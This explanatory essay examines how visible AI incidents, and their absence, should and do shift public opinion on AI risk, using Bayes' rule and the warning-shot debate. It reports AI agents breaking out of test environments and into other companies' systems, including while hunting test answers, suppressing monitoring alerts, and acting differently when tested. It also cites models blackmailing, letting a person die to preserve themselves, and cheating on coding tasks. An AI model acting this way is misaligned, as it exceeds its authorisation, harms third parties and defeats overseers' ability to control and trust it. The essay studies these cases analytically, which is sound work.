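# How visible incidents, and their absence, change public opinion about AI risk

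## The question, the measures and the AI incidents of 2026

Public opinion about AI risk is what people outside the AI industry think about the harm AI may do, and what they want governments and companies to do about it. Researchers study it mainly through polls and survey experiments. It matters to governments because many of the proposed safeguards need legislation. In September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times article *‘Significant loss of control’*, the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister called for compulsory testing of advanced AI models and a legal ban on releasing those that fail.

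Most people know AI as a chatbot that drafts emails and explains tax forms. Suppose someone has used one every week for three years without trouble, and then hears a scientist warn that later systems could escape human control. She could take her experience as evidence that the technology is safe, or she could decide that it shows very little, because the danger the scientist describes would cause no visible trouble until it was serious. Either view is defensible, and which is closer to the truth depends on how likely three years without trouble would be if the warning were correct.

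### Why some dangers may give no early sign

A danger is an unobservable risk if the people warning about it expect little or no outward sign before the serious harm occurs. They may be wrong about the danger, or only about the signs.

One reason to expect no sign of a dangerous tendency is that a system can be too weak to act on it. Suppose one of two chatbots has picked up in training a tendency to take over computers without permission. If neither can break into a computer, both will answer questions about recipes in the same way, and no user could tell them apart. The difference shows only once that chatbot is able to break in, when it can already do harm.

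OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's account of an attack that its models carried out in July, attributes much of the trouble to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by a route its developers did not intend. About a decade ago, a program learning to play a boat-racing game scored points by hitting the same targets repeatedly and never finished the course. That was funny and harmless, but in models able to find security flaws on their own, the same kind of fault led to a break-in at another company. Researchers saw the fault early, which counts a little against the idea of unobservable risk, but an ordinary newspaper reader had little reason to see a threat in a toy boat going in circles.

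A system can also behave well because someone is watching. Developers test models before release, and a model that can tell a test from real use may pass the test and act differently afterwards. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on an article that OpenAI published in December, explains that more capable models detect signs that a test is artificial and adjust their behaviour to what developers expect. The difference is not always sinister. In one recent OpenAI study, models that reasoned more about how they were being tested heeded warnings more often in real work than in similar test cases. But a difference in either direction makes a clean test result a less reliable guide to later behaviour.

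Monitoring can also fail completely. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, California's attorney general cited the company's own finding that agents working inside it were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Other harms from AI show early. If a fraudster clones a grandson's voice and empties a pensioner's account, the pensioner and the bank know within days. A translator who loses her job to software knows at once, and it shows up in employment figures later. People still argue about how much of the damage AI causes, but small cases come before large ones, and the evidence grows with the harm. The same goes for complaints about chatbots. The Associated Press reported that at least eight states had sued OpenAI before California did, claiming that ChatGPT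 hurts children and gives dangerous medical advice. These claims are still allegations, but they don't depend on a theory about future systems. For harms like these, a long period without incidents is decent evidence that the problem is small.

An obvious objection to this idea is that calm cannot disprove a warning that predicts calm, which is convenient for anyone who wants to avoid being refuted. The danger may still be real, but the people who warn of it owe the public some other way to check their claims.

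### Visible incidents and warning shots

A visible incident is a failure or harm involving AI that people outside the company can see or read about. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on before July, and OpenAI concedes that one of its teams had seen agents reach the internet against the rules in late May. None of this was visible to the public until the company published its account on 26 August.

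A warning shot is a visible incident, short of catastrophe, that could lead people to take a larger danger seriously. An incident can therefore be a warning shot even if it changes no one's mind. OpenAI itself called the July attack a "warning shot" for the company and for the world. This shows how OpenAI wanted people to see the event, but polls are needed to find out how people actually saw it.

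### Four things that polls measure

Polls on AI risk ask about at least four different things, and news reports often run them together. Typical wordings would be:

| What the pollster wants to know | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Belief that a harm is likely | "How likely is it that AI systems will escape human control within the next 20 years?" |
| Worry | "How worried are you, if at all, that AI systems will escape human control?" |
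| Salience | "What is the most important problem facing the country today?" |
| Support for a policy | "Would you support or oppose a law requiring safety tests before companies release advanced AI models?" |

Belief in an AI risk and worry about it don't always go together. Hindustan Times reported that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Two people could share that belief, yet one might sleep badly while the other hardly thinks about it. Someone else may put the chance at one in a thousand and still worry a good deal, because the harm would be so large.

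Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, as distinct from what they believe about it. The salience of AI can therefore fall when nothing about AI has changed, for example because food prices jump. Salience is also the hardest of the four to measure with a direct question, because asking "How important is AI safety to you?" puts AI safety in the respondent's mind. The sample question in the table therefore leaves AI out, so that respondents mention it only if they think of it themselves.

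Support for a policy is the weakest indicator of fear of catastrophe. A respondent may favour safety tests because she worries about fraud or her children's homework, or because she dislikes technology companies. She also gives up nothing by saying yes to a pollster. Opposition is just as hard to interpret. In remarks carried by the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), President Trump said that he thinks fears about AI are overblown and that the United States will not be "putting on brakes" while it leads China. His objection to slowing down is separate from his belief about the danger, and would remain even if he changed his mind about that danger.

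Confusing salience with perceived risk matters most just after an incident. A week of headlines can push AI up the list of national problems without changing how dangerous people think it is, and a newspaper that has only the salience figure may then report that the public has become convinced of the danger. People may also come to think AI is more dangerous but still name the cost of living as the country's main problem.

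### What happened in 2026

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from the closed environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skill and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They were looking for the answers to the test. They obtained limited private data and credentials for Hugging Face's messaging platform. In the following days they also gained control of a research cluster at OpenAI. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models were responsible. In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the incident unprecedented.

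Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into three organisations, the first of them in April. In the worst case, a model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins. Hindustan Times reported that by September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident, in which a model read a user's personal information.

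The next case dated from 19 June, when an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI had a record of the incident by 12 August and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

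On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US federal websites over the summer, and within hours it paused training of its latest models. The Los Angeles Times reported that the incidents did not appear to expose any non-public information. The pause was OpenAI's second in three months. The first, which OpenAI announced on 18 August, had stopped some aspects of training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

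OpenAI kept disclosing incidents through the autumn. On 16 September it reported six more cases and a new process for reporting them, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. By mid-October its public list had reached 19, the latest from 6 October, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. One addition was an unauthorised payment from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. On 18 November the company disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an outsider but never ran them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the Hugging Face attack was still the most severe event the company had seen, and the cases it has disclosed since then look less severe.

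The lawsuit California filed on 16 November refers to "80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that these are cases OpenAI itself reported to the attorney general, not 80 confirmed attacks, and no court has ruled on the claims.

### How the incidents came to light

The delays varied widely. The public learned of the Hugging Face attack within three days of its end, because the victim caught it. Anthropic's earliest case took about three months to surface, and 83 days passed between the Medicare access and OpenAI's email. Both developers found these problems by reviewing old records. Forlini notes that most of the 19 cases on OpenAI's list date from May or June and that the company did not discover or disclose them until months later.

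A count of visible incidents rises when systems misbehave more, but also when companies look harder. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reported cases, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. Some of that increase may be real, and some may have come from laboratories and newsrooms searching for new cases over the summer. By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of possible security incidents, according to Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*. Most people will hear of only a handful of them.

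The woman with three good years of chatbot use would not have noticed any of this while using it. OpenAI reported that the July events affected neither customer data nor how its products worked, and ChatGPT kept answering ordinary questions on the day agents were inside Hugging Face's servers. Anything she learned about the attack would have come from the news.

She could find several interpretations in the news. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a conference in November that significant "loss of control events" were already happening. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and the operators cannot stop them. The July attack fits only part of that definition, because the agents ran for days before OpenAI understood what they were doing, but OpenAI began shutting the tests down on 19 July, the day its alarms went off. Rob Bonta, the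 California attorney general, rejected talk of rogue machines and blamed a company culture that puts growth before safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Anthropic judged that its own cases were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' aims. It has an interest in saying so, although a misconfigured test environment did play a large part.

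After the events of July, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) repeated the claim when computer failures hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase in November. By then people were quick to suspect AI. The US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that a contact in the technology industry suspected superintelligence, but added that he was 98 per cent certain the failures were not cyberattacks. Investigators and the companies traced the aviation agency's failure to a router installation, the bank's to a software bug and Microsoft's to a shortage of network capacity.

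## What harmless behaviour and visible failures should teach a careful observer

A woman who has used a chatbot for three years without incident can use probability theory to work out how much that should reassure her about a warning of AI risk. She first has to estimate how likely three years without incident would be if the warning were true, and how likely they would be if it were false.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

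Bayes' rule, which goes back to the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, tells her how to change a probability when new evidence comes in. It is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a probability of 10% means odds of 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. The rule then takes one multiplication:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

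The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 makes the claim more likely, a ratio below 1 makes it less likely, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves its probability unchanged. To turn odds back into a probability, the observer divides the odds by one plus the odds, so odds of 1 to 3 (0.33) become 0.33 ÷ 1.33, or 25%.

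This example is invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Before the year begins, the observer's prior is a 10% chance that the leading AI systems are dangerous in the way the scientist described. She then watches the news for a visible incident. Safe systems have accidents too, so she allows a 1% chance of an incident even if there is no danger.

The chance of an incident if the systems are dangerous depends on the kind of danger. Suppose first that the danger usually stays hidden and has only a 5% chance of producing an incident in the year. A year without an incident then has a 95% probability if the systems are dangerous and 99% if they aren't. The likelihood ratio is 95 ÷ 99, or about 0.96, so the observer's estimate that the systems are dangerous falls from 10% to 9.6%. An incident is five times as likely if the systems are dangerous, so it would change her odds from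 1 to 9 to 5 to 9, or about 36%.

Now suppose the danger is clumsy, with a 50% chance of an incident. The ratio is 50 ÷ 99, or about 0.51, for a quiet year and 50 for an incident.

| | Danger that usually stays hidden | Clumsy danger |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an incident if the danger is real | 5% | 50% |
| Chance of an incident if the systems are safe | 1% | 1% |
| Her belief in the danger after a quiet year | 9.6% | 5.3% |
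| Her belief in the danger after an incident | 36% | 85% |

She began at 10% in both columns. After the same quiet year, her belief in the clumsy danger had fallen by nearly half, while her belief in the hidden one had barely changed. The strength of "nothing has gone wrong so far" as evidence against a danger depends on how much trouble that danger would have caused by now.

### What an incident is worth

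The jump to 85% depends as much on the 1% as on the 50%. If safe systems had a 30% chance of producing an incident, the ratio for the clumsy danger would fall from 50 to about 1.7, and an incident would raise her estimate from 10% to only 16%.

By the autumn of 2026 the higher figure was probably the better guide, because developers were searching so hard that they would have found some cases even if the systems posed no larger threat. News of one more incident was therefore weak evidence of such a threat. OpenAI's list of 19 cases did not justify 19 separate multiplications, because cases with the same cause provide largely the same evidence.

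The details of an incident can be more informative than the number of incidents. Few people would have expected anything like the July attack on Hugging Face if developers had their agents under good control. But an incident's likelihood ratio depends on the claim being tested. The attack is strong evidence that reward hacking can do serious damage, and much weaker evidence that AI will one day kill everyone, since the same attack could easily have happened in a world where developers go on to fix the fault.

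### Why the possible changes must balance

Imagine 1,000 possible worlds that match what she knows at the start. The systems are dangerous in 100 of them and safe in 900. If the danger is the hidden kind, an incident happens in 5 of the dangerous worlds and 9 of the safe ones, 14 in all, and the other 986 have a quiet year. In the 14 worlds with an incident she ends up at 5 ÷ 14, or 36%. In the 986 quiet ones she ends up at 95 ÷ 986, or 9.6%. Weight each later belief by the chance that she comes to hold it, and the average is the prior:

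*0.357 × 0.014 + 0.0963 × 0.986 = 0.10*

With the clumsy danger, an incident happens in 59 worlds and the year is quiet in 941:

*0.847 × 0.059 + 0.0531 × 0.941 = 0.10*

Textbooks call this the law of total expectation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has warned about AI for two decades, called it *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. If an incident would alarm someone, its absence must reassure them, at least slightly. The reassurance may be tiny, as with the fall from 10% to 9.6%, because a likely observation can shift belief only a little, while an unlikely one can shift it a lot.

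Yudkowsky illustrates the rule with Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how the courts had reasoned. The courts took a wicked life as proof of a woman's guilt, but they also took a virtuous life as proof, on the grounds that witches pretend to be good. They treated both fear and calm in prison as proof too. Anyone who followed a single trial heard only one argument from each pair, and it could sound sensible. Spee had seen enough trials to know both. An observer can check an AI commentator in the same way, by asking what they would have said if the year's events had been the opposite.

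Under the rule, she can still guess which way her opinion will move. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. That person should expect to become surer, but the 1% chance of a large shock in the other direction offsets the likely small increase. Likewise, in the hidden case, the chatbot user is 98.6% sure she will be slightly less worried in a year.

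Carlsmith also points out that nobody should think there is more than a one-in-*x* chance that their probability for a claim will grow *x*-fold. Someone at 1%, for example, should think there is at most a 10% chance that they will ever reach 10%. He applies this to the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in five million. Thorstad should therefore think there is no more than a one-in-ten-thousand chance that he will ever see evidence that raises his estimate to 0.2%. The limit applies to pessimists too, since someone 99.99% certain of catastrophe must think it less than 1% likely that they will ever drop to 99%.

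Carlsmith used similar reasoning to criticise his own earlier estimate. In a previous report he had put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Together these figures implied that, if such AI did exist, he would be about 92% sure of survival. He expected to be far more frightened than that, and concluded that 5% was too low. This conclusion is open to doubt because it assumes that the later fear would be justified. Carlsmith grants that someone with a phobia of flying knows their estimate of a crash will rise sharply once they board, but has no reason to raise it beforehand.

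### When the kind of danger is unknown

The chatbot user does not know whether the danger, if there is one, is hidden or clumsy. Suppose she splits her 10% probability of danger evenly between the two. Of 2,000 possible worlds, 100 then contain a hidden danger, 100 a clumsy one, and 1,800 none. The year is quiet in 95, 50 and 1,782 of these worlds respectively, so a quiet year lowers her probability of danger to 145 ÷ 1,927, or 7.5%. An incident happens in the remaining 5, 50 and 18 worlds, so seeing one raises her probability to 55 ÷ 73, or 75%.

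A hidden danger has become slightly less likely over the quiet year, with its probability slipping from 5% to 4.9%. It has still grown from half of her worry to about two thirds, because the total has shrunk.

In 1942, Earl Warren, then attorney general of California, treated the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans as the most ominous sign of all. The lack of sabotage could make a patient plot more likely relative to a hasty one, but it made both less likely relative to no plot. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who reads the absence of sabotage as evidence of a secret network must read an act of sabotage as evidence against one.

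One version of the AI argument is that a scheming system might be so careful that it caused fewer accidents than an honest one, say with a 0.5% chance of an accident each year rather than 1%. A year without an accident would then make an observer very slightly more suspicious, and an accident would cut her belief that the system is scheming from 10% to about 5%. Nobody who cites the Hugging Face attack as a warning can consistently hold this view about the same danger.

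Each additional quiet year lowers her estimate by less. If each year were an independent trial with the same chances, five of them would bring her from 10% to about 4.5%, nearly all of it hidden danger, and ten would bring her to about 3.6%. The first year alone lowers the estimate by 2.5 percentage points, while the sixth to the tenth together lower it by about one. A long safe record is therefore much better at ruling out clumsy dangers than hidden ones. Real people learn about rare events in a less orderly way. The assumption of equal chances also makes the safe record seem more reassuring than it should, because good years from models too weak to do harm are little evidence about stronger ones.

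### Evidence that arrives while nothing goes wrong

No visible incident occurs in a quiet period, but other observations keep coming in, and a careful observer can treat each of them in the same way.

Suppose a specialist who has worked inside an AI company would resign and speak out with a probability of 30% if the danger were real and 10% if it were not (these numbers are also invented). The warning is three times as likely if the danger is real, so it raises the observer's estimate from 10% to 25%. If the year is otherwise quiet and the danger is the hidden kind, her estimate falls only to about 24%, because calm was likely whether or not the danger was real. If the specialist had stayed silent, that alone would have lowered her estimate from 10% to about 8%.

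A second warning of the same strength would take her from 25% to 50%, but only if it were independent of the first. A hundred signatures on an open letter may add little to the first ten if all the signatories read the same book. Many people went into AI safety because they were already worried, so their worry is weaker evidence than that of a specialist who started as a sceptic. *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* argues that even if misaligned AI (AI whose aims differ from those its developers intended) posed very little risk, it is hard to see how researchers could become confident of that with so little evidence. Their concern may therefore largely reflect how hard the risk is to analyse. The essay does not call the concern irrational, but if its argument is right, experts would worry a good deal whether the risk was large or small, which moves the likelihood ratio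 towards 1.

Carlsmith also argues that people who used to say they would take the risk seriously once the experts did should have asked themselves how likely that was. If it was quite likely, they should already have been somewhat more worried. When the experts did become concerned, this should have worried them further only to the extent that they had not expected it.

Laboratory findings usually bear on one step of an argument. Suppose a careful observer puts the risk of an AI disaster at 10%, based on two claims. She thinks it 50% likely that training leaves AI systems with aims their developers did not intend. If it does, she thinks it 20% likely that such aims would survive correction and lead to disaster in more powerful systems. Researchers then publish experiments that raise her confidence in the first claim to 90%. Her overall estimate rises to 18%, although no one outside a laboratory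 has seen anything go wrong. If the experiments had instead lowered her confidence in the first claim to 10%, her estimate would have fallen to 2%. Experiments on the first claim can never raise her estimate above 20%, because they don't change her confidence in the second.

Worry can also rise in a quiet period because the technology arrives. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with an example about a boat on a river. The passenger thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill him, so his risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. He passes the one-mile mark without seeing a sign, and his estimate rises to 10%, although nothing bad has happened and he made no mistake earlier. As AI systems improve, someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but not certain, and a disaster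 from it unlikely, can become more worried in the same way. But the example allows a rise of only two points. A passenger whose estimate jumps to 50% when the sign fails to appear has either seen something unexpected or misjudged the river at the start.

### The charge that the danger is unfalsifiable

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. Critics say warnings about AI are unfalsifiable because the people who make them treat harmful chatbots as confirming the danger and harmless ones as compatible with it. Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom Are Now Selling You AI Doom* makes the popular version of this charge, calling the prophecy "structured to be unfalsifiable".

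Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue the point more carefully in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They criticise *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that AI trained by anything like present methods will end up with aims foreign to ours and, once it is powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. The critics run an AI company, Mechanize, and open by noting that people accuse their own work of endangering the world, so they have a stake in the answer. They ask for testable predictions about earlier and weaker systems, not for proof in the form of a hostile superintelligence, and they find that the theory behind the book's forecast makes none.

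Barnett and colleagues' main evidence is AI's harmless behaviour. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations unlike anything in its training, and rarely if ever catch it plotting against humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers repeatedly trained these systems to sound friendly, so friendly talk reveals little about their underlying motives. Barnett and colleagues respond by comparing AI to a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. He could be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

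The cookies have a likelihood ratio close to 1, since a generous colleague and a poisoner would both bring them, so they barely change how suspicious we should be. For an office colleague, that suspicion starts close to zero, because many people share food at work and almost none of them are murderers. The analogy works because of that low starting point. We have no comparable record for machines more capable than people, and the two sides disagree about how much suspicion to start with, a disagreement that chatbot conversations can't settle.

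There is also some tension between the critics' complaints that the theory is unfalsifiable and that the evidence contradicts it. The lack of visible plotting in today's chatbots counts against the theory only if the theory predicts such plotting, and in that case it is falsifiable. Barnett and colleagues can avoid this problem by directing the charge of unfalsifiability at the conduct of the theory's defenders. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, or how easy it would be to make such capable models friendly, and that the pair have treated each surprise as compatible with their views all along. Readers can check this accusation by comparing what the two wrote before and after each development.

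Pass or fail is a crude way to judge a theory. *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, by a philosopher of science, argues that falsifiability substitutes one easy test for the complicated ways in which evidence supports a theory. Likelihood ratios keep some of that complexity. If a theory gives a quiet year a 95% chance and a rival gives it a different chance, an incident doesn't refute the theory and a quiet year doesn't refute the rival, but either outcome shifts the odds between them. The real fault in a theory is a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 for everything anyone could observe before the disaster, because then no early evidence can count for or against it.

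### When the reply works

The usual reply to the charge is that the theory also makes predictions researchers can test sooner. Asbestos shows how this reply can succeed. A worker who inhales the fibres may feel well for decades before a cancer appears, so twenty healthy years are weak evidence that the job is safe. But the theory that asbestos causes cancer also predicts tumours in exposed animals and more disease among people who started the same job a generation earlier. If researchers had looked for both and found neither, the worker would have had good reason to worry less.

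Yudkowsky and Soares have attempted something like this. Barnett and colleagues quote six observations that Yudkowsky and Soares present, in their book's online appendix, as just what their theory predicts. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and scheming. In a fictional scenario written by Anthropic, several models chose to let a person die to save themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". An update made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. Some chatbot users became delusional or psychotic, or died by suicide.

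Barnett and colleagues object that all of this behaviour is recognisably human, and rare. Both sides have a point, because they compare the theory with different alternatives. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it with the view that making AI nice is easy, and the six observations do favour their theory over that view. Barnett and colleagues compare it with the view that AI picks up ordinary human faults which developers can find and fix. That view predicts the six observations about as well as the theory does, so the ratio is near 1. In terms of the two-step example, the observations support the claim that training has unintended results, but give very little support to the claim that those results will survive correction and end in disaster.

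The second claim explains why the danger is invisible. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can test their methods only while AI is too weak to kill everyone, and that the methods must work on the first try once it is strong enough. S.K. makes the same point in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a pseudonymous point-by-point response, arguing that no existing model could take over, so the absence of attempts is weak evidence about the danger. Barnett and colleagues doubt that the line between weak and strong is so sharp. They expect a long middle period in which AI can resist control in some circumstances but not in others, and developers see problems and correct them. They point out that models became far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

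The two sides' views lead to different predictions about the years before any catastrophe. If the critics are right, failures in the middle stretch should become milder or rarer as developers learn from them. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, repairs that work on one generation of models should keep failing on the next, or teach the models to hide the fault. The attack of July 2026 seems to belong to the middle stretch, because the agents could break into another company but could not stop OpenAI from shutting the tests down. Barnett and colleagues had already named reward hacking among the most plausible future risks, so the attack alone does not decide between the two views. What happens to the fault in later models will be better evidence.

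An outcome can be easier to predict than the steps that lead to it, as defenders sometimes say. An amateur playing a strong chess program can be sure of losing without foreseeing a single move. But that confidence comes from thousands of earlier games between people and programs, and humanity has never faced a superintelligence. Someone who claims to know the outcome still has to say what supports the claim, and that support should have consequences that people can look for now.

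The reply works when the earlier prediction is stated in advance, follows from the same assumption that makes the danger serious, and differs from what people who reject the danger expect. "AI will become more capable" fails the last condition because many optimists expect it too. Stating predictions so that outsiders can score them takes skill, but even a rough prediction is better than an explanation after the event.

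The reply also fails if a wrong prediction doesn't count against the view behind it. Carlsmith recalls overhearing someone worried about AI say in 2018, more or less, that evidence could raise his concern but only pure argument could lower it. The remark was offhand, and Carlsmith, who shares much of the worry, says flatly that evidence doesn't work that way.

A person may be right about the danger even if their theory makes no predictions about what happens before it. Their confidence then has to rest on argument alone, so no number of quiet years should lower it. But the Hugging Face attack should not raise it either, so they should not cite the attack as confirmation.

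## What AI-risk researchers expect warning shots to do

A careful observer can use Bayes' rule to work out how far an incident should change her own mind, but not how far it will move her neighbours or a parliament. The researchers who worry most about AI disagree about how the public will respond. Some expect visible failures to convince most people that the problem is serious. Others expect people to misread the failures or get used to them. A third group thinks no disaster is needed to persuade people, because most have yet to look at the question.

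Researchers' expectations about warning shots affect what they do in the meantime. If they expect an accident that will convince people, they can draft laws now to propose soon after it. Otherwise, they have to persuade people with the evidence that already exists.

### Failures that would persuade people

In 2020 a group of researchers discussed online which AI failures could plausibly serve as warning shots. The person who opened the discussion counted an event only if it changed the minds of more than half of the relevant people who dismissed the idea that AI could wipe out humanity. One researcher replied that almost nothing would meet that standard, and that even COVID-19 probably didn't meet it as a warning about pandemics that could end humanity.

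The same researcher expected plenty of warning shots under a more ordinary definition of the term. AI employees would embezzle money, AI assistants would threaten and manipulate their users, AI soldiers would desert, and some systems would cover up what they had done. Such failures would stay rare, but one would occasionally make headlines, and most people would come to believe there was a serious problem.

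The opening post argued that there is only a narrow range of ability between an AI too weak to scare anyone and one able to take over, and that an AI within that range would wait for a better chance. The hopeful researcher asked whether the same was true of humans. Hardly anyone can take over a country, but many people can kill or frighten others. The range is narrow only if nothing short of an attempted takeover would frighten people.

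But the hopeful forecast included a concession that developers would probably fix the clumsy failures one by one, until the only failures left came from AI systems that wait for a chance to betray people. Whether the earlier failures had served as a warning would then depend on how willing people were to generalise from them, since a developer could instead see them as solved problems.

*Preparing for a warning shot* (2026) adds reasons to expect warning shots based on how companies now build AI. Developers often retrain and replace their models, so a model with aims of its own might expect to lose them in the next round of training and act early, even with a poor chance of success. Older arguments were about a single system that would hide its aims until it was sure to win. A model confident of passing its aims on to its successor could still wait. Models are also very good at some tasks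 and bad at others, so one might overestimate its abilities and fail in public. If progress towards very powerful AI is slow or stalls, there is also more time for small-scale failures.

The post's political argument is that governments rarely act on an abstract danger, and that campaigners will find it easier to ask for a response to an accident that has happened than for a law against one that may happen. The post doesn't claim that the response will be wise. It recommends deciding in advance how to react to ambiguous events, and warns researchers against manufacturing them. One reader added that researchers who oversell weak signs will lose their credibility.

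If this position is right, a year like 2026 should leave noticeably more people thinking that AI could escape human control, and they should still think so after the news coverage fades. A rise that disappeared within months would count against the position. The attack on Hugging Face was close to what the position's supporters had described, which weakens the possible reply that the failures were of the wrong kind.

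### Failures that people would explain away

Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, used governments' response to COVID-19 to predict how they would respond to an AI accident. Early in 2021 he had urged people who wanted to reduce catastrophic risks to do all they could to make governments sensible about biology. His test was whether governments would ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more lethal or contagious in order to study them. He argued that if a pandemic that killed tens of millions could not bring about a ban, no accident would get governments to act together on AI.

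He judged that the campaign on pandemics had achieved "approximately nothing" by October 2022, and he thought AI was a much harder case. Public money pays for many biology laboratories, and he thought the risky experiments had little support beyond a handful of researchers who found them interesting. Enormous commercial interests are driving AI development, and the argument that it will end in catastrophe is more abstract.

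Soares considered two replies. The first was that AI may need only small, imprecise help from governments, a view he said he didn't really understand. The second was that the advisers who understood the danger might still have been too junior in 2021 and would carry more weight in twenty years. He had some sympathy for the second reply, but doubted that good advisers make much difference.

Soares's readers raised further objections. One listed threats that governments had acted on firmly, including the September 11 attacks, the Y2K computer bug, loose Soviet weapons and asteroids, though in some of these cases the harm never came. A reader in Britain had found it surprisingly easy to influence pandemic policy. Another pointed out that major American legislation often takes six to ten years of campaigning and many failed attempts. In support of Soares, a reader recalled that $30 billion for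 pandemic preparedness had dropped out of President Biden's main spending bill. A defender of Soares answered that he did not think governments always fail. He thought AI was harder than anything they had yet managed, so even their best past performance would not be enough.

COVID-19 is weaker evidence than Soares made it out to be, because nobody has established that a laboratory caused the pandemic. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government that responds well to clear warnings would still have had an 80% chance of leaving the research legal, and one that responds badly a 95% chance. The likelihood ratio is 95 ÷ 80, or about 1.2, so someone who began 50% confident that governments respond badly should end about 54% confident.

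One of Soares's readers had set up a prediction market, where people bet on an outcome and the price serves as a probability. The price then implied a similarly gloomy 7% chance that some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. Another reader suggested that a warning shot might work without government action, if it scared the leading companies into slowing down. OpenAI did pause some training after the Hugging Face attack, but at first for only two weeks, while the reader had hoped for a couple of years.

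Three years later, Soares returned to the subject with Yudkowsky in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online appendix to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They recall people saying in 2010 that the world would surely take notice if an AI ever lied to its makers or tried to escape. AI models have since done both in tests, and the response was a "collective shrug". They think this was partly because the signs appeared in the least worrying form. The models tried to escape only occasionally, in contrived laboratory settings, and may have been playing a role. People then no longer treat it as news when a later model tries a little harder.

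They also doubt that people would draw the right lesson from a clear disaster. They think a superintelligence would not act so clumsily that people could stop it, so any disaster that leaves people able to respond must come from a much weaker system. If a terrorist used such a system to make a biological weapon, AI companies could say that the real danger was bad people, and that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

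Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a small disaster could produce a drastic response. After September 11 the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse. Politicians might use a minor AI accident in the same way to ban superintelligence, but only if enough of them wanted the ban beforehand.

In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* (2025), Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, imagines an AI that runs intensive-care equipment and kills several thousand patients because it calculates that their deaths would minimise cost and suffering. The news would arrive one hospital at a time. One hospital would blame a power cut, another a faulty update, and a victim's family might suspect murder. By the time investigators found the cause, many people would have settled on another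 explanation or lost interest. Those who accepted the finding might argue about whether such patients should be on life support at all.

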